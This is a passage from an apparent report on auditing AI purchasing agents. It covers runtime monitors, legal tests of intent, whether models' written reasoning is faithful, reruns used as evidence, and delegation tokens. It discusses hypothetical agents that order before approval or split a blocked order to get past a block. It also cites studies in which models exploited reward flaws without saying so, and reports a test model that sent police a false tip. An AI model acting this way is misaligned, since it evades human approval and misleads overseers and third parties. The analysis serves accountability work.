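All the checks so far can run on a finished trace. A monitor can also run while the agent works and block a tool call before it takes effect. On 12 March it would have held the 12,400-euro order at 14:05, requested approval, and released the order after a manager approved it at 14:20. The parts would have arrived just as soon, without a breach of clause A.

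Xiao and colleagues compared ways of doing this in seven customer-service settings, such as a bank and a library, each with a written operating procedure. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks in each setting.

| Control | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% |
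| Temporal rules check every call | 90% | 98% |

The model judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as the temporal rules did, but it also blocked most of the permitted ones. The temporal rules did well partly because the procedures were explicit, so this result is weak evidence of how either method would handle a term that is open to interpretation.

Compliance also depends on how the software responds to a violation. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on tasks with prescribed steps. In one setting, the software refused a call that broke a rule and issued a warning, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. This raised average compliance in five models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 0.60 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two models, which already scored well, did slightly worse. When the software instead ended the run after repeated violations, three models scored lower than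 they had with no control, because they had no chance to recover.

Elkoussy and Perez used the same score to train a small model. On types of task absent from its training, average compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and correct answers from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent. The tools were artificial arithmetic functions, so the gains may not carry over to purchasing. If an operator trains its agent this way, the auditor should also use checks that played no part in the training, in case the model has learned to pass the training checks without following the rule.

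Blocking causes problems that a later check avoids. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent partway through a transaction can leave the systems involved in an inconsistent state. For example, the purchasing agent might cancel an order with one supplier just before the monitor blocks the replacement order. The monitor should therefore check the whole plan before the first step that cannot be undone. False alarms also do more harm when the monitor blocks. At the rate MonPoly flagged harmless AgentDojo runs, blocking would interrupt almost three in ten legitimate tasks, whereas a later check would only give a reviewer more to read. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using their general rules to select runs for review and advise against using them to block.

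A live monitor also has to decide using the information available at the time. If the authorisation system is down, the monitor must either refuse a large order that a manager may have approved or risk allowing one that nobody approved. An auditor can wait for a backup or the supplier's book. If both use the same trace, however, the timing does not affect the verdict on a rule like clause A. Xiao and colleagues prove that a live monitor and a later replay give the same verdict if every possible violation of the rule becomes certain at some point during the run and the conditions under which the rule applies hold.

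For the four clauses, a sensible division would be:

| Clause | Before the action | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hold every large order until a grant exists | Check all orders, including those found only in the supplier's book |
| B | Warn staff before day 30, since there is no action to block | Check once the last invoice has fallen due |
| C | Hold messages to third parties that contain a known supplier price | Have a person read doubtful messages, and compare reruns |
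| D | Remind staff when a forecast is due | Have a person judge the forecasts |

The later check is necessary even with a gate for clause A, because an order that bypasses the gate also bypasses the monitor. *VIGIL* likewise assumes that its collector captures every relevant action.

If the manufacturer does block actions, the auditor has to read the right one of the two traces that C-Trace keeps. The accepted trace omits every blocked call, so it will look compliant whenever the monitor has worked as designed. The audit trace includes the blocked and altered calls, with the reason for each decision. Only the audit trace would show the blocked 18,000-euro order that came before the two 9,000-euro orders.

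## What a record can show about intent and good faith

If a human buyer had followed the blocked 18,000-euro order with two orders for 9,000 euros each, the supplier would accuse the buyer of deliberately getting round clause A. When the buyer is an agent, it is less clear what "deliberately" means or whose intention counts. For many obligations, the auditor does not need to answer either question.

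### When state of mind matters

On 12 March the agent placed an order at 14:05, before the manager approved it at 14:20, so the buyer broke clause A whatever anyone intended. Under English law, most contractual duties can be broken without intent or fault. German law lets the buyer avoid damages if it proves that it was not at fault, but carelessness counts as fault. Outside contract, strict liability also applies regardless of fault, so the maker of a defective product generally has to compensate an injured consumer, however careful the maker was.

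The supplier may have other complaints about the same order, and some of them depend on what people knew.

| Question | What the supplier must show about people's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Did the buyer break clause A? | Nothing |
| Was the breach deliberate? | Someone at the manufacturer knew that the order needed approval and let it go out without |
| Did the buyer act in bad faith? | What its staff knew, and that an honest business with that knowledge would have acted differently |
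| Did the buyer deceive the supplier? | Someone made a false statement, such as "a manager has approved this", without believing it, and meant the supplier to rely on it |

Whether a breach was intentional can make a large difference to how much a party owes. Many contracts cap damages, but under German law a party cannot exclude liability in advance for its own intentional breach.

Only a person's knowledge counts. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a company whose AI system writes to investors. The system learns that false statements sell more, and nobody reads the messages before they go out. Making such statements is a crime only if the company knew they were false or was reckless. A company generally has a guilty state of mind only if the law can attribute a relevant person's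 state of mind to it. Here no employee knew the statements were false, so a prosecutor would probably have to argue recklessness.

In the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026), a panel of lawyers reached a similar view of deceit. According to *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, a person is liable for what an AI system represents only if they either knew enough about the content and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true.

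### How courts infer what a person intended

Courts cannot observe a person's intention either, so unless the person admits it, a judge infers it from the circumstances. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) restated the method in *Quoine v B2C2*. The judge considers the person's experience and habits, and what a reasonable person in the same position would have known. The judge also treats someone who deliberately ignores an obvious fact as knowing it.

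Suppose a human buyer had placed the order at 14:05. If the buyer had emailed a colleague "we can sort out the approval later", that would be strong evidence of a knowing breach. A bonus for avoiding production stoppages would give the buyer a motive, and five other early orders that month would suggest a habit. The auditor could question the buyer, and the supplier's lawyer could cross-examine them in court.

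*Quoine* shows how much the questioning of witnesses can matter. B2C2 used a computer program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had set the program to sell ether at about ten bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price, whenever other offers ran out. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's system made the other offers disappear, and Quoine's software then bought ether at B2C2's price on behalf of two customers. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued in its defence that B2C2 had known the trades must be a mistake.

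At trial, Mr Boonen testified that the extreme prices kept the program running and protected B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The judge believed him. A witness for one of the customers said that the firm had never contemplated trading at such prices, but gave no reasons. Nobody cross-examined the witness on that statement, so the judge accepted it too. The appeal judges were reluctant to disturb such findings because they had not heard the witnesses.

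Someone auditing an agent has a rough substitute for each kind of evidence. The agent's instructions may reveal a motive, its log may show a habit, its written reasoning may resemble the email to a colleague, and rerunning the agent can partly substitute for cross-examination. But a court first has to decide whose intention it is looking for.

### The people behind the program

Both sides in *Quoine* had left the trading to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so the people involved did not know of the contracts until afterwards. Four of the five judges therefore considered what the programmer, Mr Boonen, had known from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept those prices, and whether he set out to exploit such a mistake. They found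 that he did not, and Quoine's defence failed.

Under this approach, the purchasing agent's auditor would examine records of the instructions people wrote, the tests they ran, and the alerts and emails they received. The relevant period continues after the program is written, because the majority expressly included knowledge that someone acquires later. If an engineer learned from an alert on 3 March that the agent sometimes ordered before approval, and left it running to save time, that knowledge would be relevant to the order of 12 March.

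But nobody programmed the purchasing agent to order early. An engineer gave it general instructions, and the same instructions might produce a different action tomorrow. For almost any particular order, the programmer may have known nothing about it. An operator could benefit from testing its agent less, because the operator would then know less. The rule about shutting one's eyes covers an operator that suspects a problem and avoids looking, but not one that never considered the possibility. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for programs that could be said to have "a mind of their own", and the majority confined its test to deterministic programs.

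Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. In his view, any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mr Boonen did see it, and the next morning he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority thought the email came too late to show what he knew when the trades took place, and that his surprise suggested he had not planned to exploit an error. Lord Mance thought the email showed that B2C2 had recognised the mistake immediately, and he concluded that it should not keep the profit.

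His test works for any kind of program, because it does not depend on what a programmer foresaw. The majority objected that traders who agree to deal by computer give up the chance to check each contract one last time, and that a court should not invent that chance for them. The test also suits glaring errors, such as a price 250 times too high, better than small ones that are not obvious, such as an order sent fifteen minutes early.

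The dissent does draw attention to what people do once they discover a problem, which is often the best evidence of good faith. For example, the 14:20 approval was routine if the manager thought the order was still waiting. But if the manager knew it had already gone out and approved it to make the file look right, the supplier has evidence of a person's bad faith and needs no theory about the agent's mind. The authorisation system can help settle this if it records what the manager saw on the screen.

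### Replacing intention with care

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should use two substitutes instead of looking for a program's actual intention. First, the law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where a rule requires knowledge or purpose from a human, the people who design, maintain and use a program should instead have to show reasonable care.

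Ayres and Balkin argue that tests of actual intention exist largely to protect human freedom, which a program does not have. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a person accused of making threats understood their threatening effect, because a looser rule might frighten people out of lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin add that a firm should not be able to reduce its duties by replacing an employee with software. When a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they compare its developer to the maker of a badly designed product rather than to a reckless journalist.

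This approach makes the audit record much more useful. Without needing a theory of the agent's mind, an auditor can use the record to establish whether the manufacturer tested the agent, whether it installed a gate that held large orders until a grant existed, and how quickly it responded to alerts.

It also blurs the distinction between fraud and carelessness, which the law has good reasons to keep. Courts punish fraud more severely because the fraudster chose to do wrong. If a lapse in supervising an agent could count as intent, a firm might be found liable for fraud over conduct that would be mere negligence if an employee were involved. The presumption about consequences has a similar problem. An order sent without approval foreseeably breaks clause A, so the agent would be presumed to intend every such breach, whether it had misread a date or worked around a block.

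Ayres and Balkin keep the ordinary rules for people who use a model for their own bad purposes. A supplier who alleges that the manufacturer set up its agent to skip approvals would therefore still need evidence of what the manufacturer's staff intended. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat an AI system's own conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person.

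### Defining intention by behaviour

Some computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it in software. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this with an example in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He would still have lit it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

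Their formal definition uses three terms. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, a setting is everything the agent does not control, and utility is a number for how good a result is by the agent's own standards. An agent following policy π intentionally causes a set of outcomes O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. O is part of a set of outcomes Y (possibly O itself). Each outcome in Y has its own set of settings in which it is held fixed, and for the outcomes in O these include e. Call these sets of settings W.
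2. The agent could have followed some other policy π′, from a chosen list of alternatives, for which

```
expected utility of π
  ≤ expected utility of π′, with Y fixed in W as π would leave it
```

3. No smaller choice of Y or W satisfies condition 2.

This means that if the agent could have had the outcomes in Y anyway, some other course of action would have been at least as good. The third condition excludes side effects, such as the loss of Alice's car.

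Two hypothetical agents could have placed the order at 14:05. Both believe that waiting for approval will lose the parts to another customer. The first agent's only goal is to secure the parts, and the second's only goal is to keep the order from being reviewed by a manager. Each goal is worth 10 points to the agent that has it.

| Agent's goal | Orders now | Waits | Waits, parts guaranteed | Waits, no review guaranteed |
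|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the parts | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Escape review | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first agent would get just as much utility from waiting if the parts were guaranteed, so it intended to secure the parts and skipped the review only as a side effect. The second would get just as much utility from waiting if nobody were going to review the order, so it intended to escape review. Most people would say the same about two human buyers. But both agents leave the same log entries, because no field records an agent's utility.

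Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on how the analyst models the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that intention is "very much model dependent". In one of their cases, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one person will stop it before it kills five others. The agent intended the death if the analyst models the collision and the death as one event, but only the collision if the analyst models them separately.

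The same thing can happen to the first purchasing agent. The table treats the missing review as a side effect. Suppose the analyst instead models the review as the cause of the delay that loses the parts. Guaranteeing that there would be no review would then also secure the parts, and the 0 at the end of the first row would become 10. Under this model, the agent intended to escape review as a means of getting the parts, even though the agent and its log are unchanged. A supplier and a manufacturer would each have an expert to defend the model that helped their case.

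Ward and colleagues also offer a version that does not require knowing the agent's utility. The investigator fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent makes the best choice under every such change and switches course only when it gains by doing so. Real language models do not reliably meet these conditions.

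One of their own tests with GPT-4, now an old model, shows what can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the added sentence alerted it to what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The behavioural test is also so broad that a thermostat would pass it by switching off when the room is already warm.

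### What the agent's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness can log it. Suppose the text before the 14:05 order reads, "Stock runs out on Thursday. Order now and request approval afterwards." If a human buyer had written this in an email, it would nearly prove that the breach was deliberate. In an agent's log, its value as evidence depends on how well such text reflects what caused the agent to place the order.

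Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' explanations often left out a planted bias that had changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two newer models trained to reason at length. They asked questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

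A second experiment gave worse results. The researchers trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let wrong answers earn reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned exploiting it less than 2 per cent of the time.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued later in 2025 that these tests made written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR made the hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, the reasoning almost always showed that the models had used the hints.

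The purchasing agent's reasoning is therefore more likely to show a plan with several steps, such as splitting a blocked order and spacing out the parts, than the influence of a single sentence about low stock. If the reasoning mentions skipping approval, that is evidence that the model took the rule into account, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence of innocence. Some vendors also return only a summary of the reasoning, so the auditor may be reading a paraphrase.

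Vendors have since replaced the models in these tests, and the percentages may be quite different for the agent that placed the order. The manufacturer can measure the rate for its own agent only by running it again.

### Questioning the agent by rerunning it

*Put the Car on the Stand* (Judson et al., 2024) compares this kind of investigation to cross-examination. In its example, an investigator of a self-driving car crash asks what the car would have done in other circumstances, for instance if another car's turn signal had been off, and uses each answer to choose the next question. The paper's software converts the car's decision program into a logical formula. A solver then determines whether the program could behave in a given way in any situation that fits the investigator's description, including situations nobody has tried.

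No current method can do this for a large language model, which is far too big to analyse as a formula, so the auditor has to sample the model's behaviour instead. Suppose the log shows that the model read a notice about a stock shortage shortly before 14:05. The auditor reruns the March version of the agent 100 times with the notice and 100 times without it. The agent orders before approval in 40 of the runs with the notice and in 3 of the runs without it.

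Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million such experiments, so the notice clearly made early orders more common. Without the notice, about 3 runs in 100 would have ended in an early order, so at most about 3 of the 40 early orders would have happened anyway. If the reruns accurately reproduce the conditions in March, the probability that the agent would have waited on 12 March without the notice is at least 37 in 40, or about 92 per cent.

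That estimate depends on the notice being the only difference between the two sets of runs. Any extra paragraph might distract the model from the approval rule, so the auditor should also try a notice of the same length about something harmless, such as the canteen menu. The reruns can also test whether the written reasoning reliably includes the causes of the model's actions. If it does, the shortage should appear in the reasoning for at least 37 or so of the 40 early runs. If it appears in only ten, the auditor should place little weight on what is missing from the March log.

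The 40 and the 3 do not show that the agent was trying to evade approval. The shortage may have made it treat the order as an emergency, or it may have lost track of the rule in a long set of instructions. To separate these explanations, the auditor can keep the shortage notice and change something else:

| Change | What a fall in early orders would suggest |
|---|---|
| The supplier promises to hold the parts until evening | The agent ordered early to secure the parts |
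| The instructions repeat clause A next to the notice | The agent had lost track of the rule or given it too little weight |
| Managers approve within seconds | The agent was avoiding the delay and not the review |

One sign of evasion would be that the agent ordered early more often when a manager was likely to refuse, even when the parts were safely reserved. The two 9,000-euro orders allow a clearer test. The auditor removes the block and reruns the agent from just before the 18,000-euro order. If the agent then almost always places a single order, it split the original one because of the block. In the behavioural sense that Ward and colleagues define, the agent intended to get past the block.

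Even that result would not make anyone at the manufacturer guilty of a deliberate breach. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately, by comparing how likely a bad outcome was under what a person did and under what they could have done instead. For an engineer who added the shortage notice, blame would be 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37, or less if leaving the notice out would have had serious drawbacks. They would use the probabilities the engineer should have known, just as a doctor who never read a drug's warnings cannot plead ignorance. Such a figure could support a charge of carelessness.

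To prove a deliberate breach, the supplier would need to show that someone at the manufacturer knew what the agent was doing. The June reruns show only what the manufacturer could have found out. If its engineers had run the same 200 tests in February and emailed the results to the head of purchasing, who then left the agent running unchanged, that email would be far better evidence of intent than anything in the agent's log.

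## Tracing an action to the person who answers for it

An email like that is useful only if the auditor knows whose inbox to search. The supplier's order book shows that an order came from the manufacturer's account, but not who was responsible for it. To trace the order to a person who can answer for it, the auditor may have to go through an ordering tool, one or more agents, the firm that runs them and a manager who approved the purchase. The auditor needs a record for each connection.

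### The links and their records

An auditor may need to establish identity (which agent or person acted), authority (whether someone entitled to permit the action had done so) and liability (who has to pay or put things right). The auditor can settle one of these and still be unsure about another. Nobody knows who sent the 13,100-euro order of 18 March, but the manufacturer will probably have to pay for the parts because the order came from its account. Everyone knows that the agent sent the order placed at 14:05 on 12 March, and the dispute is about authority.

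Nian and colleagues describe a chain that usually runs from a user to an agent, then to an add-on, a tool and an outside service. In one of their examples, a first agent passes a task to a second, which picks a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call, but not that the first agent started the task or that the second chose the add-on at runtime. An auditor would blame the second agent and might never look at the first.

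The manufacturer would face the same problem if it added a planning agent that reads the production schedule and tells the purchasing agent what to buy. The table lists the links for a large order.

| Link | Record that proves it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's order book to ordering system | The same order number in both | The agent ordered by email |
| Ordering system to purchasing agent | The agent's own identifier, checked at sign-in | People and the agent share an account |
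| Purchasing agent to planning agent | The request as sent, with both agents' identifiers | The log keeps only the last agent's call |
| Agents to manufacturer | A dated register of agents, each with a responsible employee | Someone reuses an old agent's identifier |
| Order to approving manager | A grant for that order and amount | Only the harness recorded the approval |

The employee named in the register as responsible answers the auditor's questions about how the agent was set up. The manager answers for the approval. Neither normally owes the supplier anything under the contract.

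### What a grant contains

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a way for outsiders to check whom an agent acts for. Their design builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. One signed token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and limits what the agent may do. A service that receives all three can check the delegation without trusting the agent's description of it.

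Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues also start from OAuth in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026). They combine existing standards into what they call an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the text, which is still a draft and is now named draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

Under the AIMS draft, each agent has one unique identifier and a short-lived credential that proves the identifier is its own. The language model must never have access to the credential, since instructions planted in a document could cause the model to reveal it. When a person delegates a task, they sign in to the authorisation system and approve the access. The system then issues the agent a token, which carries the permission to whichever service the agent uses.

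For the 15,000-euro order of 12 March, which a manager approved at 09:10 and the agent placed at 11:30, the token might contain:

```
agent          purchasing-agent-07
on behalf of   the manager's account
for use at     ordering system
permission     place order 4470 for 15,000 euros, excluding VAT
issued         12 March, 11:28
expires        12 March, 11:33
grant number   G-2291
```

The permission line is more specific than the draft requires. Many OAuth tokens carry only a broad permission such as "place orders", which would work for an order of any size. The draft's closest equivalent is a transaction token, which can include the amount and is valid only for that transaction. Kasselman and colleagues recommend these tokens when a request passes through several internal services, because someone who found an ordinary token in a log file could reuse it with a larger amount.

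The limits work only if the ordering system checks them when the order arrives. It should confirm that the token is genuine and current, that the right agent is presenting it, and that the order number and amount match. If the agent asks for 15,400 euros, the system should refuse and record the refusal.

Checking a token's signature and expiry time does not show whether approval has been withdrawn. If the manager withdraws approval at 11:29, an ordering system that makes only those checks will still treat the token as valid at 11:30. The ordering system can avoid this by checking the token with the authorisation system each time, or by subscribing to notices of withdrawn permissions. The draft requires a system that receives such a notice to act on it without undue delay. For 38 large orders a month, checking each time adds almost no load.

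An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, with no person involved. That token may prove that the agent had access to the ordering system, but it is no evidence that a manager approved anything, so an auditor should not count it as a grant under clause A.

Delegation between agents is harder to control. The OAuth token exchange standard lets a token list the agent now acting and, nested inside, the agents that acted before it. Services must base their decision on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only. Naming the planning agent in a token would therefore help an auditor reconstruct the chain of delegation, but it would not stop the purchasing agent from exceeding the planning agent's request.

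*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it can never give to another agent, and signs grants with a separate issuer for each customer. If the platform reused identifiers, an auditor in June might attribute a March order to an agent that did not exist until May.

Even a firm that follows AIMS can have too little evidence for clause A. The draft's minimum audit record covers the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the action requested, the decision, the time, the risk assessment and any revocation. It does not cover the details of the action, as Zhao points out, so the amount of an order could be missing unless the manufacturer adds it.

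### Why a click in the agent's window is not enough

Suppose the manufacturer explains the late grant of 12 March this way. Its harness logged a click on an "approve" button under the manager's account at 14:03, two minutes before the 12,400-euro order went out. The manufacturer argues that this click was the approval and that the grant at 14:20 only formalized it.

The log entry fits that account, but it also fits several others:

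- The manager read the order and approved it.
- The window showed a different order, or the right order with the wrong amount.
- Somebody else clicked on the manager's unlocked computer.
- The harness recorded a click that never happened.

An argument like Zhao's proof about unlogged actions applies to approvals. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action and its details. If no independent record shows that approval for one of the actions, the records could be the same whether or not anyone gave it, so a sound rule can never return "supported". This holds even when the audited party recorded the approval itself, or when an independent record omits a required value, such as the amount.

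In Zhao's invented case, an agent emails a document to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window. The authorisation system's complete log has no grant for the email, so the email violates the firm's policy. The chat log establishes only that the interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account, though the user may well have wanted the email sent.

The manufacturer could use that last point in court. Clause A requires a manager's prior approval but doesn't mention grants, which the parties introduced when they turned the clause into a testable claim. If the manager testifies that they read the order at 14:03 and clicked, a judge may believe them and find no breach, even though the March claim remains contradicted. The parties could rule out this argument by amending clause A so that only a grant counts as approval.

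Kasselman and colleagues also say that local confirmations, such as a click in the agent's window, "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Under their draft, the authorisation system could send a notification to the manager's phone, and the manager would approve the order there. For clause A, the notification should show the order number and amount. They concede that the protocol they suggest for this is not very well suited to confirmations in the middle of a task.

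A grant also doesn't show that the manager read or understood the order. Zhao prefers that people approve actions in limited batches, because someone who has to confirm every action may stop reading. Clause A rules out batches, but 38 requests a month is fewer than two per working day, so a manager should be able to read them all.

### Signed purchase mandates

Payment firms have been working on a similar problem, since a bank has to know whether a customer agreed to a purchase that an agent made. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. If the shopper is present, the seller signs the contents and price of the cart, and the shopper then signs them too. A shopper who will be away can sign an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an end date.

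OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. Its payment token works with only one seller and has a maximum amount and an expiry time. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol followed in October 2025 and deals mainly with identity. The agent signs its requests so that a shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. The table compares the launch versions with what clause A requires.

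| Instrument | What it fixes | Evidence of approval under clause A |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 cart mandate | The items, the price and the seller | Strong, if a listed manager signs before the order |
| AP2 intent mandate | Conditions for a later purchase | Too general, since it does not name the order |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | The seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time | Weak, since the amount is only a ceiling |
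| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol signature | Which agent is visiting the shop | None |

All these instruments are less useful for the supply contract because the manufacturer pays up to 30 days after the invoice, whereas online shoppers usually pay when they order. A mandate that a manager signs at payment therefore comes too late for clause A. The manufacturer could use the cart mandate's format and have the manager sign each order before it goes out.

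A signature also proves only that someone or something used the signing key. If the harness can sign with the manager's key, the mandate is no better evidence than the click. The key should be on a device that the manager controls and the agent cannot reach.

### Whose act it is in law

The law on automated contracts is older than language models and fairly clear about who is bound. Forty-nine U.S. states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Section 14 allows the parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the agents did. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The official comment explains that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent the person uses as a tool. A party can prove that the record was the person's act in any manner, including by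 showing how well a security procedure works.

Under section 9, an agent's own credential and a signed token are good evidence for attributing an order to the manufacturer, while a shared password is poor evidence. But attribution doesn't show that a manager approved the order. The same order can bind the manufacturer to pay for the parts and put it in breach of clause A.

UETA's drafters assumed that programs would stay within their preset instructions. They foresaw that later programs might learn and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent with those abilities in mind.

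The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template from the United Nations' trade law commission, lets parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. However, the other side may not rely on an action if that person could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

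If the purchasing agent orders a hundred times the usual quantity, the supplier might be unable to enforce the order under the Model Law, because it knows the normal pattern. This exception would not cover an order placed only fifteen minutes early, because the supplier would see nothing odd about it. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it, but the two firms could write a similar rule into their contract.

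*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) shows that an operator can expect little sympathy if it blames its software. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted another page of the website. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this a "remarkable submission", held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. His main evidence was his own screenshot of the conversation, so his case did not depend on the airline's logs. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, though its reasoning is hard to fault.

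California has since put part of that reasoning into a statute, AB 316. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault, but each of these arguments depends on records.

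An agent may need permission from the owner of a system as well as from the person it serves. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal judge in California found in March 2026 that Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The judge issued an injunction, which an appeals court soon put on hold. An auditor should therefore check whether both the operator and the owner of each outside system allowed the agent in.

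### Dividing the loss

Whether the manufacturer can pass on a loss from an unapproved order depends on what went wrong, and the audit record is the main way to find out.

| Cause of the unapproved order | Record that would show it | Who might reimburse the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignored a clear instruction | The instructions, the model version and reruns | The model's developer, if its contract promised more |
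| An update to the harness removed the approval step | The harness's change history | The harness vendor, up to any cap in its contract |
| The manufacturer let the agent order without a grant | The permission settings | Nobody |
| An engineer switched off the approval gate | The record of who changed the settings | The engineer, within the limits of employment law |

Developers usually limit their liability in their terms of service, so the manufacturer may recover little from them even with a perfect audit record. A user who gives the agent a task can also be responsible. The manufacturer's users are its employees, and the supplier can normally treat their conduct as the manufacturer's. The user of a consumer shopping assistant is the customer, who will usually have to pay for a purchase within the limits they set.

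Courts sometimes let an injured person sue the developer directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him at many employers. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could count as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a collective action. The judge did not find in either ruling that Workday had discriminated.

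The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers individuals who suffer harm such as injury or damage to private property, so the supplier could not use it to recover lost profit. Records still matter to developers under the directive, because a court can order a defendant to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if the defendant refuses.

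The law is least settled when several agents, perhaps from different firms, contribute to one outcome. Suppose the planning agent overstates how many parts the factory needs, and the supplier's sales agent offers a discount that expires in ten minutes. The purchasing agent then orders without approval. Each agent may have stayed within its permissions until that order.

Reruns would not show a court how to divide the loss. Suppose the purchasing agent orders early in 40 runs out of 100 with both influences present, in 2 without the inflated forecast and in 3 without the discount. Removing the forecast would prevent 95 per cent of the early orders (38 of 40), and removing the discount would prevent about 93 per cent (37 of 40). These figures add up to far more than 100 per cent because most of the early orders needed both causes. Nian and colleagues suggest recovering the whole network of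 interactions in such cases rather than a single chain, but even with a complete map, a court would still have to decide what share of the loss each firm should bear.

If both agents that contributed to the breach belong to the manufacturer, how they influenced each other doesn't matter to the supplier, because the manufacturer answers for both. Here the supplier's own sales agent also contributed, so the manufacturer may argue for lower damages. That argument would be unlikely to excuse the breach itself, because Clause A has no exception for tempting offers.

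### The false police tip

In a 2026 incident, Anthropic was the developer, operator and user of the agent at once. In an automated test, the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing and submitted a tip through the page's form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which was written as if by a witness who remembered seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

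The instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. An auditor checking the model's conduct against them would therefore have to decide whether a false tip was "destructive", a term as open to interpretation as "reasonable" in clause D.

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

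The website's record showed that the tip had arrived and what became of it, but the police had not traced the tip to Anthropic from that record. Anthropic's log showed which model wrote the tip and under what instructions. A verified agent identifier would have linked the two records immediately, but a police tip line has good reasons to accept anonymous messages. On sites like that, tracing an agent depends on the operator searching its own logs and admitting what it finds.

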